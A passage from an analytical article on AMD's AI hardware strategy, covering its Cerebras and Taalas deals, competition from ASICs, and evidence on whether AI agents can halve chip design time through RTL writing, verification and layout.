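| Memory speed | 23.3 terabytes a second | 21,000 terabytes a second |

The Cerebras chip's memory is about 900 times as fast as the MI455X's but a tenth as large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Without counting space for KV caches, it would fit on two MI455X GPUs but need 12 Cerebras chips. The speed is therefore expensive and makes most sense for customers who will pay for quick answers.

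The partnership is a change from December, when AMD saw too little stability to use separate hardware for the two stages of inference. It doesn't make AMD an ASIC designer, because the chip belongs to Cerebras. In GamesBeat's *Why AMD CEO Lisa Su is so confident about the AI boom*, a journalist asked whether the deal was a stopgap while AMD built something similar. Su denied that and said she expected operators to divide AI work among more types of chip.

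Two weeks later AMD agreed to buy Taalas, a Toronto start-up whose chips are far more specialised than a TPU. A TPU can load a new model from memory, but Taalas builds one model's numbers into the circuits. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*, explains that this avoids the limits of memory speed and power. Taalas says its chips can produce results thousands of times faster than GPUs, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* ("AMD buys Taalas, a start-up making custom chips for AI inference, in pursuit of Nvidia"). By August, Taalas had developed a chip that ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and was preparing products for larger models.

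However, a company that replaces its model also has to replace the chip. Taalas therefore needs customers who will keep a model for years, or a very cheap way to make each new version. A chip with the model wired in also still needs ordinary memory, because each user's KV cache is different and grows during the conversation. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history would probably benefit less than a chatbot answering short questions.

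AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* ("AMD completes $2.9 billion purchase of Taalas, targeting AI inference"), puts the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional. AMD plans to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator range and develop systems that use it alongside AMD GPUs. AMD now owns an AI ASIC design, which it didn't when Su spoke in Taipei, but it has yet to show that large customers will buy its AI ASICs.

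Nvidia made a similar move earlier. 권 reports that Nvidia bought the assets of Groq, a maker of fast inference chips, for about $20 billion in December 2025 and later released a chip solely for inference. Both companies still expect to sell mostly GPUs, but neither seems to think GPUs are best for every kind of inference.

### Do ASICs take sales from AMD's GPUs?

Investors have worried that ASICs could hurt AMD more than Nvidia. A cloud company that wants to depend less on Nvidia can buy AMD's GPUs, but it can also design its own accelerator or rent Google's. At the Barclays conference, the moderator asked whether Google's success in selling TPUs to other companies was reducing AMD's market.

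Hu and Ramsay replied that customers want flexibility and that the market is big enough for both types of chip. Su praised the TPU at the UBS conference but said it lacked a GPU's flexibility and "the same capabilities to do training and inference". That understates what current TPUs can do, since Google uses them to train and run its Gemini models. The flexibility argument is stronger for customers with many kinds of model than for Google, which can design its models and chips together.

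AMD's agreements since late 2025 partly support its reply. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have agreed to install up to 14 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs between them despite having access to ASICs, so they evidently want both. But 14 gigawatts is the maximum, and in December 2025 Hu called only OpenAI's first gigawatt a commitment. AMD also had to offer OpenAI a large block of almost free shares. The agreements don't show how many GPUs the customers would have ordered without ASICs.

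ASICs can also reduce AMD's profits even if AMD loses no orders to them, because a customer with another option can demand a lower price. Hu said in December that AMD's GPU margins were slightly below the company's average. She attributed this to AMD putting market share first, which might be expected of a company facing strong alternatives.

### Host CPUs for ASIC servers

A server full of ASICs still needs a host CPU, so AMD can sell CPUs to a data centre that doesn't use its GPUs. Kovar reports that AMD has won large orders for host CPUs from several of the largest model developers and cloud providers, including OpenAI.

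AMD can't count on every ASIC owner to buy its CPUs, however, because Google and Amazon have their own, and Intel and Arm compete for the other customers.

Host CPUs also bring in much less money than GPUs. Su said at the UBS conference that each gigawatt of OpenAI's GPU order was worth "double-digit" billions of dollars to AMD. Arm estimates that a traditional AI data centre uses 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt, which is about 156,000 of AMD's largest Turin chips. These would cost about $1.9 billion at list price, and large customers normally get a discount. If a customer filled a one-gigawatt data centre with ASICs and bought every CPU from AMD, AMD would earn less than a fifth of what it would from GPUs.

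Agents could make up much of the difference. Arm expects a data centre built for agents to need four times as many CPU cores, which would cost about $7.5 billion per gigawatt at the same list price. Arm sells CPUs, so it has reason to estimate high. But if its estimate is even roughly right, AMD could lose the accelerator order to an ASIC and still make a large CPU sale.

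## Can AI halve the time it takes to develop a chip?

AMD now develops several kinds of server CPU, new generations of GPUs and, since it bought Taalas, AI ASICs. Shorter projects would let it react sooner when demand changes, as demand for CPUs did in 2026. According to techsoda1, a leading chip takes two to three years to go from planning to mass production, so halving that would leave 12 to 18 months.

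The start and end of that period are undefined. "Planning" could begin when AMD approves a project or when its architects first discuss one. In his interview with Mark Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, Cutress distinguished the two- or three-year design cycle from the five to seven years of early research with manufacturers. Halving the design cycle would be much easier than halving both.

The goal also has no target date and isn't tied to a particular chip. A GPU that reuses most of an earlier design takes less work to develop than a CPU with a new core, so AMD could reach the goal for one chip and miss it for another.

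### The stages of a chip project

Chip companies seldom publish how long each stage takes. The durations below are assumptions for a 30-month project, in the middle of techsoda1's range.

1. Architecture (5 months). Architects decide how many cores the chip will have, how large its caches will be and how it will connect to memory. They try out their choices in software simulations. AI can suggest alternatives and run many more simulations.
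2. Writing the RTL (12 months, alongside verification). Engineers describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog. They call this description RTL, for register-transfer level, because it sets out how data moves between small stores called registers at each tick of the clock. Language models can write and edit RTL much as they do software.
3. Verification (the same 12 months). Other engineers simulate the RTL and check that it behaves as the specification requires. AI can write tests, find parts of the design that no test has reached and trace the causes of failures.
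4. Physical layout (6 months). Software converts the RTL into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. AI can search for settings and arrangements that save power or space.
5. Tape-out. The company sends the finished layout to the factory, which makes a set of masks, the stencils that print the circuits onto silicon. AI can help with the final checks.
6. Fabrication (4 months). The factory makes and packages the first chips. AI design tools do nothing to move a wafer through the factory faster.
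7. Testing first silicon (3 months). Engineers run the real chips at different speeds, voltages and temperatures. AI can write test programs and search the logs, but many tests take a fixed amount of time.
8. Respin, if necessary (6 months). If the chip has a fault that engineers can't work around, they correct the design, pay for new masks and repeat stages 6 and 7.

The stages overlap more than this list suggests, since verification usually continues during layout. Verification is also the largest job. *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 50% to 60% of total project time for an ASIC.

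### How much faster would design have to be?

Let *D* be the number of months before tape-out and *F* the months of fabrication and testing that AI can't shorten. To halve the total, design has to become faster by a factor of

*D* / ((*D* + *F*) / 2 − *F*).

In the 30-month project, *D* is 23 and *F* is 7. Halving the total to 15 months leaves 8 months for design instead of 23, so design has to be about 2.9 times as fast.

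A respin changes the result a lot. Adding one to the same project makes it 36 months long, with a target of 18:

| Old project | New project | Fixed months in new project | Design time | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months, no respin | 15 months, no respin | 7 | 23 → 8 months | 2.9 times |
| 36 months, one respin | 18 months, one respin | 13 | 23 → 5 months | 4.6 times |
| 36 months, one respin | 18 months, no respin | 7 | 23 → 11 months | 2.1 times |

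Avoiding the respin therefore helps more than the six months saved would suggest, because it cuts the necessary speed-up from 4.6 times to 2.1. Papermaster told Cutress that AMD traditionally planned two passes through the factory for a CPU, allowing for one respin, but nearly always aims to sell the first version of a GPU.

But seven months may be too short for a new server CPU. AMD announced in April 2025 that it had working silicon for Venice, its 2-nanometre CPU, and announced the increase in production 13 months later. Some of that wait was probably because TSMC was still preparing the new process for mass production. If 13 months of a 36-month project are fixed, design would again have to be 4.6 times as fast to halve the total, even without a respin.

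Faster verification alone wouldn't be enough either. Suppose verification accounts for 60% of the 23 months before tape-out. Even if AI cut that time to zero, the 30-month project would still take about 16 months, one month over the 15-month target. AMD would have to speed up several stages.

### Can agents write and test RTL?

The broadest public test of this work is NVIDIA's CVDP benchmark. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (June 2025) introduced it with 783 human-written problems in 13 categories, including writing RTL from a description, fixing bugs and building tests. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (March 2026) still described the best models' scores as relatively low.

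Three months later an agent solved every problem in nine of the categories. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HORIZON, an NVIDIA system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The agent edits the design and runs the benchmark's tests. HORIZON saves the new version if it passes and records the failure if it doesn't, and the agent then tries again without human help.

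| CVDP task | Solved after the first round | Further rounds to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Completing unfinished RTL | 3.2% | 82 |
| Writing RTL from a description | 19.2% | 24 |
| Modifying RTL | 10.9% | 36 |
| Fixing bugs | 25.7% | 13 |
| Writing programs that check results | 3.8% | 19 |
| Writing assertions (rules the circuit must obey) | 79.1% | 1 |

The first-round scores show how much the agent relied on feedback. Models still fail many problems when they get only one try. *RTL-Interact* (October 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained for chip design solved 48.7% of CVDP problems on the first try and 68.9% within five tries. That model is much smaller than the best general models, so its scores are a poor guide to the limits of AI.

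Needing 82 more rounds matters little to a chip company if each round is cheap. A bigger problem is that HORIZON started with tests that determined when it was finished. On a new chip, engineers have to write those tests, which is a large part of verification. Yu and colleagues say their results don't mean agents have solved hardware design, and they expect the quality of verification to become a main bottleneck.

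A design can also pass weak tests and still be wrong. *GateTruth* (2026) checked benchmark tests by planting small faults in correct designs and counting how many the tests caught, a method called mutation testing. Across 46 designs, the tests caught a median of 74.0% of the planted faults. One reference design failed its own tests even without a planted fault. CVDP's tests can't be checked this way because NVIDIA withholds the correct solutions to keep them out of models' training data.

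In Goli and colleagues' system, AgentDV, agents write the tests themselves. AgentDV starts with the RTL, a written specification and a list of the chip's control registers. An ordinary program uses the list to work out what each register should contain, so the language model can't invent the expected values. The model then writes tests, and AgentDV runs each one before accepting it. The model has up to five more rounds to write tests for lines of RTL that no earlier test has reached.

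With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 80.9% of the tests that ran also passed. Together the tests covered 74.5% of the lines of RTL. A run took about 150 seconds and cost about 11 cents per design. When Goli and colleagues asked for a complete set of tests in a single prompt, they got nothing usable.

At that price AgentDV could save engineers a good deal of routine work, but it is far from replacing them. Before paying for masks, a company would want tests for nearly all of the missing quarter. The pass rate comes from tests run on designs that Goli and colleagues treated as correct, so it measures how rarely the tests raised false alarms, not how many real bugs they would catch. A test can also reach a faulty line without detecting the wrong result.

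### From circuits to whole processors

Other agents have designed complete, though small, CPUs. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes Design Conductor, a system from the start-up Verkor that directs existing language models. It turned a 219-word specification into a finished layout in 12 hours. The CPU is based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone can use without paying for a licence.

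Those 12 hours cover stages 1 to 4. Verkor had checked the chip only in simulation, and nobody had manufactured it. The layout used a design kit that Arizona State University and ARM developed to imitate a 7-nanometre process, and no factory makes chips from that kit. The layout would have to meet all the rules in a real factory's kit before tape-out.

Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, went further by running an agent's design on real hardware, using an FPGA, one of the reprogrammable chips described earlier. The design completed 8,000 rounds of CoreMark, a common test for small processors, in 10.95 seconds. It also ran 18 of the 19 programs in a second test suite. The other program didn't fit into the CPU's 32 kilobytes of instruction memory.

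AMD's products are much larger. According to techsoda1, Su said that the MI450 GPU combines more than 20 chiplets and over 300 billion transistors. Much of the work on such a chip goes into making the parts work together, keeping them cool and distributing power among them, and designing a small CPU core offers little practice at that. But research is moving towards harder designs. *From Seed to BLOOM* (November 2026) covers the automatic improvement of an out-of-order core, which rearranges instructions to avoid waiting. Fast server CPUs use cores of this type.

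OpenAI tested its own models on two established RISC-V designs, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task, a model had to make the existing RTL faster. In the other, it had to design the core from only a written specification. 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* ("OpenAI and AMD squeeze another 14% out of a flagship GPU") reports that OpenAI scored 9,881 attempts. A design got zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original.

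The models generally did better when they started from the specification. This may be because they didn't have to work around someone else's decisions, but the task was also easier in some respects. A new design could leave out features of the original, such as its performance counters, and the limit of 16 times the area was very generous. OpenAI also estimated the speed of each design before layout, when the length of the wires is still unknown.

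Each new AMD server CPU reuses much of the previous one's design and has to run the same software, so agents at AMD will often face the task on which OpenAI's models did worse.

### A year's progress in five months

The strongest evidence from AMD's own products came six months after Su spoke, when OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* on 18 November 2026. It includes OpenAI's work with AMD on a flagship GPU. By OpenAI's account, its models improved parts of the design by up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA). The two companies say they made about a year's worth of engineering progress in under five months. Ferreira (2026) uses the word "allegedly" when reporting this claim in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*.

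The models rewrote RTL for circuits that calculate, control other circuits or move data. After each change, chip-design software from Synopsys checked that the circuit behaved as before and measured its PPA. AMD put some of the changes into a design that it has since sent to a factory, and is saving others for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important parts of its next flagship CPU.

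Making a year's progress in five months means working at least 2.4 times as fast. If every stage before tape-out sped up by 2.4 times, those stages would take 9.6 months instead of 23, and the whole project would take 16.6 months instead of 30. That would cut development time by about 45%, close to Su's goal.

But the figure comes only from models improving existing circuits. The circuits' correct behaviour was already known, so the software could check each change by comparing the new version with the old one. A new feature has no old version to compare with. "A year's worth" is also an estimate of how long the engineers would have needed, and AMD hasn't published how it arrived at it.

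The 14% is hard to interpret too. As 雷峰网 points out, OpenAI didn't break it down into power, speed and area, and it doesn't mean that the finished GPU will be 14% faster. The gain also may not shorten development, because AMD could either stop optimising sooner or keep to the old schedule and sell a better chip.

Both companies gain from good news about the project. OpenAI sells the models and holds a warrant for AMD shares, while AMD sells GPUs to OpenAI. AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is more convincing than the percentages, because a mistake would require a new set of masks and delay the chip by months.

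### Jalapeño's nine months

The best-known example of a fast project is Jalapeño, a custom accelerator that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware describes it as reticle-sized, meaning about as large as a factory can print in one piece. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone "from design to production in nine months" with help from OpenAI's models.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) described the same nine months as running from initial design to tape-out, a very different end point. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August and planned to start using it by the end of the year. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists what remained after tape-out: testing the silicon, raising the yield, building the chip into systems and finishing the software.

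The starting point is also uncertain. Jon Peddie Research puts the time to tape-out at roughly 16 months, while OpenAI's count is nine. Adding the illustrative seven months for fabrication and testing gives totals of about 23 and 16 months. Compared with a 30-month project, Jon Peddie Research's total is a cut of less than a quarter, and OpenAI's is a cut of nearly half.

The models improved some circuits. One multiplier became about 15% smaller and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two, which OpenAI has confirmed on real chips. The team estimates that such changes reduced the area of the logic gates by about 13% in one type of calculating unit and 10% in another.

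SemiAnalysis accepts that AI accelerated the project but also credits a large budget, practical design choices and an exceptional team. Broadcom's long experience with custom accelerators must also have helped. No one has built the same chip without AI, so no one can say precisely how much of the speedup came from AI.

Jalapeño was also easier to develop than a server CPU in one important way, because OpenAI writes the software that will run on it and can program around a quirk in the chip. Venice has to run decades of other people's x86 programs, and AMD can't ask its customers to change them.

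### AlphaChip

An earlier result shows how hard it can be to establish what AI contributed. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published an AI method in *Nature* for floorplanning, the part of physical layout that involves placing a chip's large blocks. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

The program learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns from a score. It placed one block at a time, and when all the blocks were in position it received the score

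−wire length − *λ* × congestion − *γ* × density.

Here *λ* and *γ* are weights that the researchers chose. Shorter wires save time and power, while the congestion and density terms penalise layouts that leave too little room for wires and gates. The program was trained on earlier chip designs before starting on a new one. The paper reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who could take months.

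Researchers inside and outside Google disputed this. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt as much of the method as it could and found that a commercial layout tool and simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power, so it hadn't tested their method at all. Critics answered that Google had not released the data needed to settle the dispute.

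*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 and investigated. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum with more details from the Google team. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs, for more blocks each time. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate much more of chip design.

Google's use of AlphaChip in real products is good evidence that its layouts work, but it is still unclear how they compare with the best alternatives. Even if the original claim was right, it covered only one part of one stage of chip development. If AlphaChip saved a full month, it would shorten a 30-month project by about 3%.

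Software companies adopted similar ideas at around the same time. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in 2020, and its main rival, Cadence, launched Cerebrus in 2021. Both tools use reinforcement learning to choose the settings of ordinary layout software. Cadence advertised up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better PPA for Cerebrus. These are sales claims, and "up to" can refer to a single favourable block. If AMD's engineers already use such tools, today's development time of two to three years already reflects some of the time that AI can save in layout.

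The newest products combine the design tools with language models. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys. According to 雷峰网, the two companies want to train a model to run the tools itself, read the reports and propose the next version of a circuit.

### Rare faults

Verification engineers have good reason to distrust a design that has only passed many tests. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible input pairs. Checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. In 1994 Intel had to offer replacements for Pentium processors that got roughly one in nine billion random divisions slightly wrong, and it set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

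Timing faults are even harder to find. Suppose an AI model removes a register from a circuit to save space. The circuit may work correctly while data flows without interruption. But if the next circuit pauses just as new data arrives, the new data may overwrite the old result because there is nowhere else to keep it. A test that never combines a pause with new data will miss the fault.

Engineers can partly answer this objection with formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that two versions of a circuit behave the same way for every allowed input. The proof protects against an AI model's mistakes as well as a person's, so engineers can let AI try major changes at little risk. This works best for small circuits, because larger ones have so many possible states that the software may never finish.

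A proof also needs a correct statement of what the circuit should do. If an agent misreads the specification and writes both the circuit and the rules for checking it, the two can agree and both be wrong. AgentDV avoids this for control registers by taking the expected values from the design files. Most of a processor's behaviour has no such list of expected values, and people still have to decide what counts as correct.

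Finding more bugs before tape-out would shorten projects even if nobody wrote RTL any faster, because any serious bug that is missed could cause a respin. On the assumptions above, avoiding one respin cuts a 36-month project by 17%. Comparing AMD's respin rates before and after it adopted agents would therefore be a good way to measure progress, but AMD doesn't publish them.

### Training data and trade secrets

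Language models learned to program from enormous amounts of public software. Public RTL is much scarcer because companies such as AMD keep their designs secret. Students and hobbyists wrote much of what is available. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* noted in 2025 that chip design had benefited much less from language models than software had.

The shortage matters less when a model can learn by practising. RTL-Interact first trained a model on examples and then let it work with real design tools, which raised its first-try score on CVDP by 6.2 percentage points. The model scored slightly higher than the much larger one that had produced its examples. HORIZON needed no special training, since GPT-5.3 used the test results to identify what was wrong. AMD also has decades of its own RTL, bug reports and test results, which no outside developer can match.

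A second problem with using that archive is that AMD's unreleased designs and TSMC's design kits are confidential. A company can keep everything on its own computers by running a model whose weights are public, but the results can be much worse. When Goli and colleagues replaced Claude with two such models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, the average pass rate fell from 80.9% to about 60%. Each run also took 10 to 12 minutes instead of two and a half, though on a machine with only two GPUs. Newer open models would probably narrow the gap.

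The alternative is a contract with an AI company, and AMD evidently decided this was safe enough for part of a flagship GPU. The choice is more sensitive than usual because OpenAI designs an accelerator that competes with AMD's. Neither company has published the terms that protect AMD's designs.

### How AMD uses AI

AMD had been using AI in chip design well before the Taipei summit. Papermaster told Cutress that the company was making great progress with it in physical layout. He said he was most excited about verification, where agents were testing more of each design and finding bugs earlier. AMD uses tools from suppliers such as Synopsys to turn RTL into gates and lay them out. It builds roughly half of its AI tools itself, mainly to apply what its engineers have learned about packaging, cooling and power.

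He also said AMD wants to stop planning a second pass for CPUs and get every design right the first time, because a set of masks costs many millions of dollars and testing takes thousands of sample chips. If AMD succeeds, the two-pass projects in the table above will need only one pass, and the remaining speed-up will be much more realistic.

Some of the time saved comes from emulation, which is older than today's AI agents. An emulator is a large machine that imitates an unfinished chip, running its RTL far faster than an ordinary simulation. Synopsys (2026) reported in July that AMD had used Synopsys's ZeBu emulators to develop and test software for the MI455X GPU well before the first chips existed. Emulation doesn't shorten fabrication, but it lets programmers work while the chips are being made. Synopsys sells the emulators, so it has an interest in promoting their benefits.

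AMD has also been training its staff in AI. According to techsoda1, Su said the programme began 18 months before the summit and had become compulsory within the past year. Engineers, salespeople and marketing staff each take courses designed for their jobs. She admitted everyone was still learning by doing and nobody had worked out the perfect approach.

A slow start would be normal, because engineers have to learn the tools, connect them to AMD's existing software and find out which results they can trust. According to Futurum Group, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has warned that hardware agents can't simply write, compile and test code as software agents do. Papermaster expected chip design to change completely, but over "the next five-plus years".

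Since May 2026, AMD has shown that AI can improve its circuits quickly, and it has sent some of those circuits to a factory. But it hasn't named a chip that it developed in half the usual time. It hasn't had time to finish one that it began after the summit, because even on a 12-to-18-month schedule, a chip it started planning in May 2026 would reach mass production between May and November 2027.
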